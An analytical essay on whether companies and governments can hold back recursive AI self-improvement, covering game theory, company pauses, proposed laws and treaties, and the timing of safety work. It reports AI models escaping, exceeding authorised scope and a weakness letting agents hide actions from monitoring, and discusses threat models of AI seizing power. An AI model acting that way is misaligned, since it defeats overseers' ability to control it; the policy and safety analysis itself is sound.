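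A third contribution is more secure software. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that AI labour could make it much harder for rogue AIs to copy themselves out of a company or break into other computers. The improvement might be dramatic if AIs could formally prove enough of the world's code secure. This could prevent builds that depend on stolen chips or weights, and slow down a rival that would otherwise steal the leader's model. But better security wouldn't stop a company from training a successor on its own chips, because the company doesn't need to break into anything.

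Finally, a weaker AI could do alignment research, which Carlsmith considers the most important use of AI for safety. Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that solving alignment faster than people can might be the pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong place to start, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considers both even more dangerous than designing microscopic machines. Christiano replies that people can check the AI's proposals, which in almost every field is much easier than coming up with them. As the previous section showed, checking is harder for some questions than for others, and whether a successor is safe is one of the hard ones.

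Alignment research doesn't prevent or delay anyone's project, and some of it may speed projects up by making AI more useful. It could still matter more than the other three. If researchers found a cheap method that clearly worked, most companies would want to use it for their own protection, and there would be fewer dangerous successors to prevent. The owner Herd describes, who orders an obedient AI to take over, would remain a problem.

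### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated their case in a 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. They also return to the idea of using AI to solve alignment, arguing that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too clever to trust, while one at merely human level would fail, as human researchers have so far.

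Some researchers reply that the AI doesn't need to surpass human geniuses. It may be enough to align a system that is only just able to take over the research from people, then leave the harder cases to that system and its successors. The earlier answer about speed and numbers applies here, since thousands of ordinary researchers working quickly could get much further than the few hundred people who have tried. Others object that nobody knows how to give even a weak AI particular goals. They are right, but mistakes with a weak system are more likely to leave time for another attempt.

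The two authors now want an international ban on research toward superintelligence. Soares calls for one in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how it might work. A ban doesn't require a powerful AI, and people could impose one now if enough governments wanted it. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he couldn't find such an option. He might answer that he meant acts within reach of a few people at one company, and that he still doesn't expect governments to agree.

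So the argument depends mostly on the second premise, at least if it means that one project has to stop all the others against their will. On that reading, the third premise is almost certainly true. The other projects include companies with AI about as good as the leader's, and states with armies, and no AI that is safe because it is weak could force all of them to stop. But if the strongest states want to stop, a weaker AI only has to help them find the few who don't comply, which it can do without being able to defeat anyone.

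## Can companies and governments hold the stronger system back?

While no AI can yet resist them, companies and governments could agree not to build a stronger one, so they would not have to outmatch it. Whether they would agree depends on what each expects to gain by building it and what each expects the others to do.

### A game with two builders

Conitzer ends his article on recursive self-improvement with a game for two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player either starts building ever stronger successors or holds back. A player who builds gains 1 but causes an expected damage of $d$ to both players, so if both build, each suffers $2d$. In each cell of the table, player A's result comes first.

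| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | $1-2d,\ 1-2d$ | $1-d,\ -d$ |
| A holds back | $-d,\ 1-d$ | $0,\ 0$ |

Building changes A's result by $1-d$ whatever B does, so A gains by building whenever $d$ is below 1. But if both build, each ends up with $1-2d$, which is a loss whenever $d$ is above 1/2. The table below shows A's results for the values Conitzer tries, and its last row uses a different assumption about the damage.

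| Damage | Both build | Only A builds | Only B builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 1/4$ | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| $d = 3/4$ | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| $d = 3/2$ | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| $d = 3/2$, and two builds are no riskier than one | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

At $d = 1/4$, both players build and are better off than if neither had. At $d = 3/4$, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by building whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. At $d = 3/2$, a player loses more than it gains by building, even if it has no rival.

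This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as people often describe the AI race, only when $d$ is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer says most people at the AI safety meeting he attended in October 2026 would put $d$ well above 3/2. If the companies shared that view, and the damage really added up, nobody would need an agreement.

This changes in the last row of the table, where the process either always ends in catastrophe or never does, no matter who starts it. A second build then adds no risk. If B holds back, A should hold back too, since 0 is better than −1/2. But if B builds, A faces the full danger anyway and should build too to get the benefit, since −1/2 is better than −3/2. The game now has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither player can improve on alone. In one, nobody builds, and in the other, both do, although both players would prefer the first.

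Conitzer compares the race between AI companies to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too. He finds it hard to see why both would light candles unless they had drifted into it, perhaps because they had always lit tiny ones and the shop now has only huge ones. AI companies may likewise have drifted from a fairly safe race into one that isn't.

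For an agreement, it matters a great deal which of these games the players are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gains by cheating even if it is certain that B will keep its word, so the agreement needs a penalty. At $d = 3/4$, any penalty above 1/4 is enough. In the game with two equilibria, A has no reason to cheat as long as it trusts B. If A thinks B will build with probability $q$, it does better to build only when

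$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{d}.$$

At $d = 3/2$ the threshold is one in three, and at $d = 10$ it is nine in ten. So the more dangerous the players think building is, the less reassurance they need to hold back. But holding back gets harder with more players. If a company has four rivals and gives each an independent 90% chance of holding back, it faces a 34% chance that at least one will build, just over the threshold for $d = 3/2$.

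The truth about the damage probably lies between the two assumptions, as Conitzer says. A bigger simplification is that both players know $d$ and agree on it. A company that believes $d$ is 1/4 will build no matter how much it trusts its rivals, so better evidence of danger could help an agreement more than better inspections would. In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also rejects the assumption that $d$ is fixed. He thinks careful builders can make the risk very small but need time to do so.

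### What the companies have done

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, post-training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs related to cybersecurity and the unreleased Astra model stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. But OpenAI says this didn't halt all research.

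The second pause, which followed the escape of 20 September, was broader. According to The Tribune, it ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed both training and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

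In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was costly but probably good. However, shelving the release prevents the model from building a successor only if OpenAI also keeps it out of the company's own research.

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In February 2026 its rival Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more dangerous models, and dropped a similar pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A player in the last row of the table should reason the same way. The new policy also makes Anthropic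 least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is when everyone has the least time to be careful.

Anthropic still delays work when it chooses to. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had called for a general slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The Hugging Face incident had also made him worry that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

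He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who think delay is pointless, but it depends on the companies spending the time on alignment.

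Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step is legally difficult because competitors who agree to slow development may break competition law. He says some forms of coordination would need government support.

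Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that companies were arguing for caution while raising large sums to go faster. A company can agree with step two without giving anything up as long as nobody proposes an actual limit.

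Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Its suspicion is understandable, because from Beijing the proposal looks like a request to stay behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and that he says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

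By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Six technology companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends similar steps but has no legal force. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that letting evaluators in is an excellent commitment, but that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

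He also wants Amodei to answer a question that Conitzer's game makes precise, which is whether Amodei would support a pause that everyone joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If he objects only because rivals wouldn't join, he prefers the outcome where nobody builds but doesn't expect to reach it. If he would reject even a pause that included everyone, he must believe that building is worth the risk. He cites both the danger of an authoritarian state building powerful AI first and the benefits of AI, so it's hard to tell whether either reason would be enough for him on its own.

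### What Congress might do

Unlike a promise, a law could carry a penalty. The most drastic proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

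The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House version generally covers any system trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. The run of 100,000 chips described earlier would pass that threshold in about a day and a half, so the bill would cover every frontier model. The department could adjust the threshold each year, and would have to, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability.

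During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. The ban on modifying matters because it also covers successors made by retraining an existing model. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order dangerous systems off the internet or have them made inoperative.

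Some employees of AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. An OpenAI safety researcher said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the most specific case against the bill. It mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. It lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. He also objects that it punishes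 recklessness as well as intent.

His reading seems right, and a law that makes existing products illegal overnight would be very hard to pass. But the draft sensibly covers use inside a company, where successors are built, and applies before a superintelligence exists. It is hard to decide where to draw the line, because AI takes over research gradually. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue for years about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Conitzer notes that there may be no natural moment when somebody presses the button, but that people could create one by defining a red line.

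Representative Ro Khanna has targeted self-improvement more directly. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes his late-September plan for a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that autonomously change their core goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company, as in Amodei's first step, but would report directly to the agency. The act would make it a crime for employees to disable kill switches or monitoring.

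If the final text bans only what a model does "on its own", a company might comply by having a person approve each step. The ban would then not stop people from approving whatever the AI proposes. The training licence looks more useful, because the agency could refuse it whether or not a person approved each step.

Neither proposal had become law by the end of November. Cappelletti thought the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement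 alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could also veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The companies' lobbying will matter too. Amodei says he will make strong federal legislation one of his top priorities, and his November outline includes his proposed waiting period. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that works on AI law, praised the essay in a post reprinted by Common Dreams, but pointed out that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft, would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, though he says he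 would love to be wrong. Anthropic can easily prove him wrong by publicly backing a bill that contains what Amodei describes.

### A verified agreement between states

An American law wouldn't bind anyone in China. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements, and other governments have begun to ask for them. On 28 September a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asks for an international institution that doesn't exist yet. Brakel (2026) says in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* that this was the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks. A hotline helps after something goes wrong, but it doesn't limit what either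 country builds.

The most complete design for such limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they are computing. The members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without that ban, better algorithms would let developers train increasingly capable models under the same cap.

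The plan relies on very few companies making the most advanced chips. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes enforcing similar caps partly through security features built into the chips, like those in modern phones. He would cap the compute used to run models as well as to train them, so that no system can operate too fast. Without a cap on running models, a company with a modest model could run a million copies of it as researchers to work on a successor.

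The main objection is that states could cheat. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites the difficulties Anthropic itself lists: training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, chips have many innocent uses, and whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. Earlier arms treaties took decades to build up inspections and trust. Goldstein adds that China, which Anthropic's report didn't mention, probably won't agree while it is trying to catch up.

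Defenders of verification can reply that inspectors don't have to find a hidden run if they can count the chips as they leave the factory. The count would have to be very accurate. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, so inspectors who accounted for 99% of them would still miss 200,000, enough for two of the frontier runs described earlier. But a state could use those chips to cheat only if it had collected most of them and kept the site secret. An agreement could start with new chips, whose makers know where they went, and old chips would gradually matter less.

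Research is harder to track than chips, but inspectors can watch a few thousand specialists, and most new ideas need experiments that use compute. As AI takes over the research, though, inspectors will learn less from watching specialists and have to rely more on the caps. The institute concedes in its draft that advances in AI could make its plan less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

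In Conitzer's terms, inspections work best in the game with two equilibria. At $d = 3/2$, a state only needs to be more than two thirds sure that its rival is holding back, and imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence. If governments think they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they will also need a way to punish cheaters.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One answer is to threaten the data centres of any state that cheats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centre if nothing else works. Because each state expects this, none of them tries.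 *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers are already in this position.

No state has to trust another for this to work, which is its great advantage over a treaty. It also changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a state expects to gain 3/4 by building alone, as in Conitzer's game at $d = 1/4$, and rivals have an even chance of destroying the project. Building then pays only if

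$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c > 0,$$

where $c$ is what the state loses if they succeed. If it would lose more than 3/4, it should hold back, even though it thinks the technology is fairly safe.

It is hard for rivals to know when to strike. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event, but a company that retrains its model every few weeks may never do anything that looks like a bid for dominance. If rivals wait for clear evidence, they may be too late, especially if successors start to arrive quickly on chips already installed. But striking early risks bombing an ordinary data centre and starting a war. A state that expects an attack can also spread its chips out or bury them.

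Supporters can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, as the calculation shows, and that states could announce in advance what they won't tolerate, such as handing AI research entirely over to AI. Governments have lived with vague nuclear red lines for decades. This argument is persuasive for a government that weighs its chances carefully, but less so for one that believes it is about to lose the race, because it may expect to lose more by holding back than by being attacked. Sabotage also delays a project without removing the reasons for it, so rivals would have to be ready to repeat it.

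A treaty could make sabotage the penalty for breaking it, and its inspectors could reduce the risk of a state striking by mistake. If states relied on the threat of sabotage without a treaty, each would have to guess what the other's data centres were doing.

### The case against holding back

The most obvious drawback of holding back is losing whatever the stronger system would have achieved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Tom's Hardware found a reply to Ansari's call for a pause in which a user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life.

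These losses can be compared with the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If stronger AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. A delay that made human extinction less likely by one percentage point would save 80 million of the people now alive, on average. Even a reduction of one hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by even that much, but if people waste the year, the 600,000 die without any reduction in the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a pause would merely postpone it, can reasonably oppose a pause.

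The loss also depends on what a ban covers. Aguirre wants to keep developing powerful tools for medicine and science while preventing systems that combine great intelligence, generality and independence. Today's general models already do some of this scientific work, so a ban as broad as Schlangen's reading of the Sanders bill would cause a much greater loss than a ban on letting AI build its successors.

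Restrictions could also concentrate power. A government that wants to entrench itself could use an agency that decides who may train a model, and inspectors who know what every large group of chips is doing. Licensing may also protect the companies that already have licences. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned, in response to Amodei's November essay, that regulators who can't tell which models are dangerous might give risky development "a stamp of approval". Governments may also exempt themselves. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, and an agency that depends on frontier models won't want to stop using better ones. But continuing the race could concentrate power even more, since the winner would control the strongest system, if anyone does. A restriction that also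 applies to the military, and that courts and rival parties can challenge, seems less dangerous than continuing the race.

The hardest objection to answer is that careful developers would pause while careless ones kept going. If American companies are nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals and pause for a year, they may finish the pause three months behind. The stronger system would then still be built, by people who had refused to slow down. The same thing can happen between two companies in one city, which is why Amodei believes a careful company does more good by staying at the front than by leaving the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's success also pushes other companies to move faster. He also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that Chinese companies would advance the frontier very far on their own.

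If he is right, the nine months in the example are misleading. Companies that learn from the leader's published methods, or train on its models' answers, would slow down when the leader did. They might close most of the gap during the pause and then find progress much harder. A country that paused alone could watch whether its rivals slowed down, and resume if one began to pull ahead.

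## When does the safety work have to be done?

A pause is useful only if people finish the necessary safety work during it. If the argument is right, that work has to be done earlier than the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose a company has a system, A, that is excellent at AI research and unremarkable at everything else. A builds B, which is so good at hacking and deception that nobody can shut it down. B then builds C, which surpasses people at everything. Solving alignment just before C arrives would be too late, because nobody can prevent C once B is running, so the work has to be finished before A builds B.

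So the deadline is the arrival of the first system able to build a successor that nobody can control. That system, A in the example, may be fairly harmless itself. It may also arrive some time after the first system that satisfies step 1, since a successor can be stronger than its maker and still be under control. If people can stop A from building B, they can use A for other things and put off building B for as long as they like, provided everyone else with a similar system does the same.

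### How much has to be ready?

In another essay from 2025, Carlsmith asks when people need to have solved the alignment problem, and his answer depends on an AI's goals and opportunities as well as its abilities. An AI that seizes power has to make plans, carry them out and consider seizing power as one of its options. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. If it must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, it has no time to benefit from breaking into more computers. Finally, it has to prefer seizing power to its best alternative.

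To explain the last condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, minds stealing and fears getting caught. Her employer therefore doesn't need perfectly honest staff, because fairly honest people and good security together are usually enough.

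Carlsmith thinks a similar mixture could work for AI systems that are not yet fully superintelligent. It would work much less well for an AI that could easily take over in many ways, because such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method its scruples allowed.

So before the deadline, people need only enough control over A to keep it from building B, not a complete solution to alignment. They need a much better solution before they let anyone build B. But they have to apply Carlsmith's conditions to B as well as A, because a model with no long-term goals could still follow an order to build one that has them.

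Carlsmith also points out that by the time the first superintelligent AI arrives, somewhat weaker AIs will already have improved computer security, and some may be helping to watch it. He thinks this might well keep any single AI from being able to take over at will. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation where people keep their power only because their AIs don't try to take it or because active restrictions hold. If the AIs supposed to watch the others also stopped following instructions, people would have few defences left.

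### Why the date is uncertain

The people closest to the work disagree about how near the deadline is. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty-one clearly addressed whether present trends would bring AI to the level of human AI researchers, and 12 of those thought so. But 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would compound.

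The interviewees suggested milestones to watch for, ranging from top results in the International Mathematical Olympiad to an AI that trains and deploys a new model by itself. AI has since passed some of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have matched the best human performance at the Olympiad, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a system that repeatedly changes its code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change. This has not ended the disagreement. A milestone that seems like a clear warning beforehand can seem ordinary once AI reaches it, particularly if people can still point to something the AI does badly.

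Governments could set a more precise threshold, but Field's interviewees were split on where to put it. A precise threshold is easier to enforce than a vague one but matches the danger less closely. For example, an inspector can check a rule that no model may complete more than 90% of a fixed set of research tasks, but a model that scores 85% might be able to build an uncontrollable successor, and one that scores 95% might not.

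Outsiders may also find out late about a model capable of AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly said what they expected companies to do with such a model, only four expected a public release. A company that finds the model very useful for its own research has a reason not to sell it to rivals.

Another problem is that the deadline depends on a successor that doesn't exist yet. People can measure how well A does research, but they can't see directly that nobody can control B until somebody builds it and fails to control it. A's abilities can also change without new training. If engineers give it better tools in September, it may be able to do things it couldn't do when they tested it in March. The company might then pass the deadline on a day when it has no new model to prompt a safety review.

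This uncertainty is a reason to aim for an early date. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years. A plan that finishes at the median date, five years from now, has a 50% chance of being late, and even a two-year plan has a 20% chance. So someone who thinks the deadline is probably far off can still have good reason to start now.

### Early work and late work

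In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that the value of a year's work on reducing existential risk depends greatly on when somebody does it, and that some considerations favour early work and others late work. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The main reason to wait is that people understand a danger better when it is near. Ord calls the difficulty of foreseeing distant dangers nearsightedness. For example, a researcher in 2014 could not have studied how a language model's written reasoning reveals its plans, because no model then wrote out reasoning that anyone could usefully monitor. Amodei similarly compares early alignment research to studying human psychology in bacteria. Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the last two years,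 and says he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

Early work is better for changing course. If a field is about to spend ten years on a method that can't work, someone who shows this in the first year saves far more effort than someone who shows it in the ninth. Early work is also better for building a field. A researcher who spends one year training two people, each of whom then works on the problem for ten years, adds 20 researcher-years in exchange for one. If only six months are left, the same year of teaching adds nothing. Researchers also benefit more from improving their own skills or tools if they do it early.

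The last consideration is what Ord calls serial depth. In some tasks, each step needs the result of the one before. Adding more people at the end won't help much with these tasks, so work on them has to start early.

Ord concluded that people should focus on course-setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, and do more of the direct research on particular risks afterwards. That decade is over and some of the dangers are now close enough to study, so his reasons for waiting are weaker for AI than when he wrote. Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, matters more now because there may be less time for long tasks.

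Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes a similar dilemma for policy. Rules that come too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting for a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He suggests that companies adopt imperfect rules now, see what goes wrong and keep revising them, much as they develop their products. This is sensible, because the first version of any safeguard will probably have faults, but it works only while people can recover from them. For example, a company can repair monitoring that turns out to miss a certain kind of message, but it can't rely on trial and error to avoid building a system that nobody can shut down.

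### A worked example

Some tasks are large, and others are slow. AI can help much more with the large ones. Suppose that preparing for the deadline takes 5,000 researcher-years. There are 1,000 researchers, AI makes each of them ten times as productive, and they have six months. They can then do

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5{,}000$$

researcher-years of work, which is just enough.

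Now suppose that one part of the task is an experiment that takes two years. For example, researchers might want to see whether a model's goals stay the same while it works with real people over a long period and receives regular updates. The experiment doesn't need many staff, and everyone else can work while it runs. If $W$ is the total work in researcher-years, $N$ the number of researchers, $s$ the factor by which AI speeds them up, and $L$ the length of the experiment, the time they need is

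$$T = \max\left(\frac{W}{N s},\ L\right).$$

| Speed-up from AI | Time without the experiment | Time with the two-year experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5 years |
| 4-fold | 15 months | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 2 years |
| 100-fold | 18 days | 2 years |

If the window lasts six months, no amount of AI labour can make the plan work. The researchers have to start the experiment at least 18 months before the window opens.

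Anthropic makes a similar point about medicine in a passage that Conitzer quotes, where it says more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI might shorten some experiments. Researchers could learn how a model behaves after two years' worth of computer work in about 12 days by running it at 60 times human speed. But they can't speed up the people it works with, and replacing those people with simulations would only show how the model behaves with simulations.

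The tenfold speed-up is also optimistic. With the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the 1,000 researchers would finish only 2,000 of the 5,000 researcher-years of work in six months.

A further difficulty is that AI speeds up the people who are building the successor too. Let $N_a$ researchers work on the preparations, with a speed-up of $s_a$. Let $C$ be the amount of work that remains before some company reaches the deadline, $N_c$ the number of people doing it and $s_c$ their speed-up. The preparations are ready in time if

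$$\frac{W}{N_a s_a} < \frac{C}{N_c s_c}.$$

If AI helps both groups equally, $s_a$ and $s_c$ cancel, and the group that would have finished first without AI still finishes first. But the two-year experiment still takes two years, so an equal speed-up makes it more likely to finish too late. People who expect AI to solve its own safety problems therefore need a reason to think that it will help safety work more than other work, or that companies will give safety a larger share of their AI.

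### Can people leave the work to AI?

If AI did all the alignment research, the number of human researchers would hardly matter. Conitzer says this plan to automate the research is popular among safety-minded people in and around the frontier companies. He welcomes some help from capable AI but objects to full automation, because creating the AI researcher would then be the last alignment work people do.

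His reasoning is that once people start the AI researcher and leave it to supervise all later systems, the outcome depends on whether they aligned it well enough beforehand, and nothing they do afterwards affects it. He allows one possible exception, in which the AI faithfully simulates human beings and asks them for their views. Nobody can build such a faithful simulation today. An unfaithful one would depend on what the AI had learned about people, which is part of what its makers were trying to get right.

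People could stay involved in automated alignment research and check it as it proceeds, but Conitzer doubts that they could keep up if successors improved very quickly. If companies are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he would rather they had this research than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His impression is that even people who are enthusiastic about automated alignment research don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

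AI may also help less with alignment than with other research. Field points out that people can test whether a program runs, but nobody has an answer key for which scientific ideas will turn out to be good. Anthropic's agents had a score to improve in their alignment experiment, but no score measures whether a successor would behave well if it were certain that nobody could stop it.

A small part that AI can't speed up could use all the available time. Suppose AI makes 4,000 of the 5,000 researcher-years a hundred times faster and doesn't help with the other 1,000. The 1,000 human researchers then need

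$$\frac{4{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 100} + \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 1.04$$

years, or about twice the six months they have. They could do better by hiring more people for the slow part, if they knew beforehand which part it was.

This is a reason to be careful with the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is hopeless. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a great deal of useful work from AI systems that lack long-term goals or don't understand their own situation well enough to seek power. Such systems could look for security flaws, run experiments and criticise one another's results while people still decided what to believe. In the example, people would be using A before anyone built B. To do this safely, they would first need good evidence that A reports its results honestly. The tests that provide this evidence are needed earlier than the rest of alignment research, before people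 rely on A for anything important.

### A waiting period for new models

People can also try to delay the deadline. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier.

The speed limit is the most important of these for the deadline. Amodei says recursive self-improvement covers a range of activities, though people often treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a future AI might build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reprints Amodei's suggestion to draw a line between them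 with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could make this period much longer.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, so researchers can use a new model for it from the start.

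The exemption would help with the problem that AI speeds up both safety and capability work. Suppose a new model makes researchers ten times as productive and the previous one made them eight times as productive. During the waiting period, safety researchers would have a speed-up of 10 and capability researchers a speed-up of 8. That advantage is useful, though not large, and it would be larger if each new model were a bigger improvement.

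The waiting period also matters more as successors come faster. If nobody can begin the next model without the help of the one just made, a 60-day wait makes each generation a third longer when a model takes 180 days to make, and more than five times as long when it takes 14 days. In practice a company would continue its research with the previous model during the wait, so the actual effect would be smaller.

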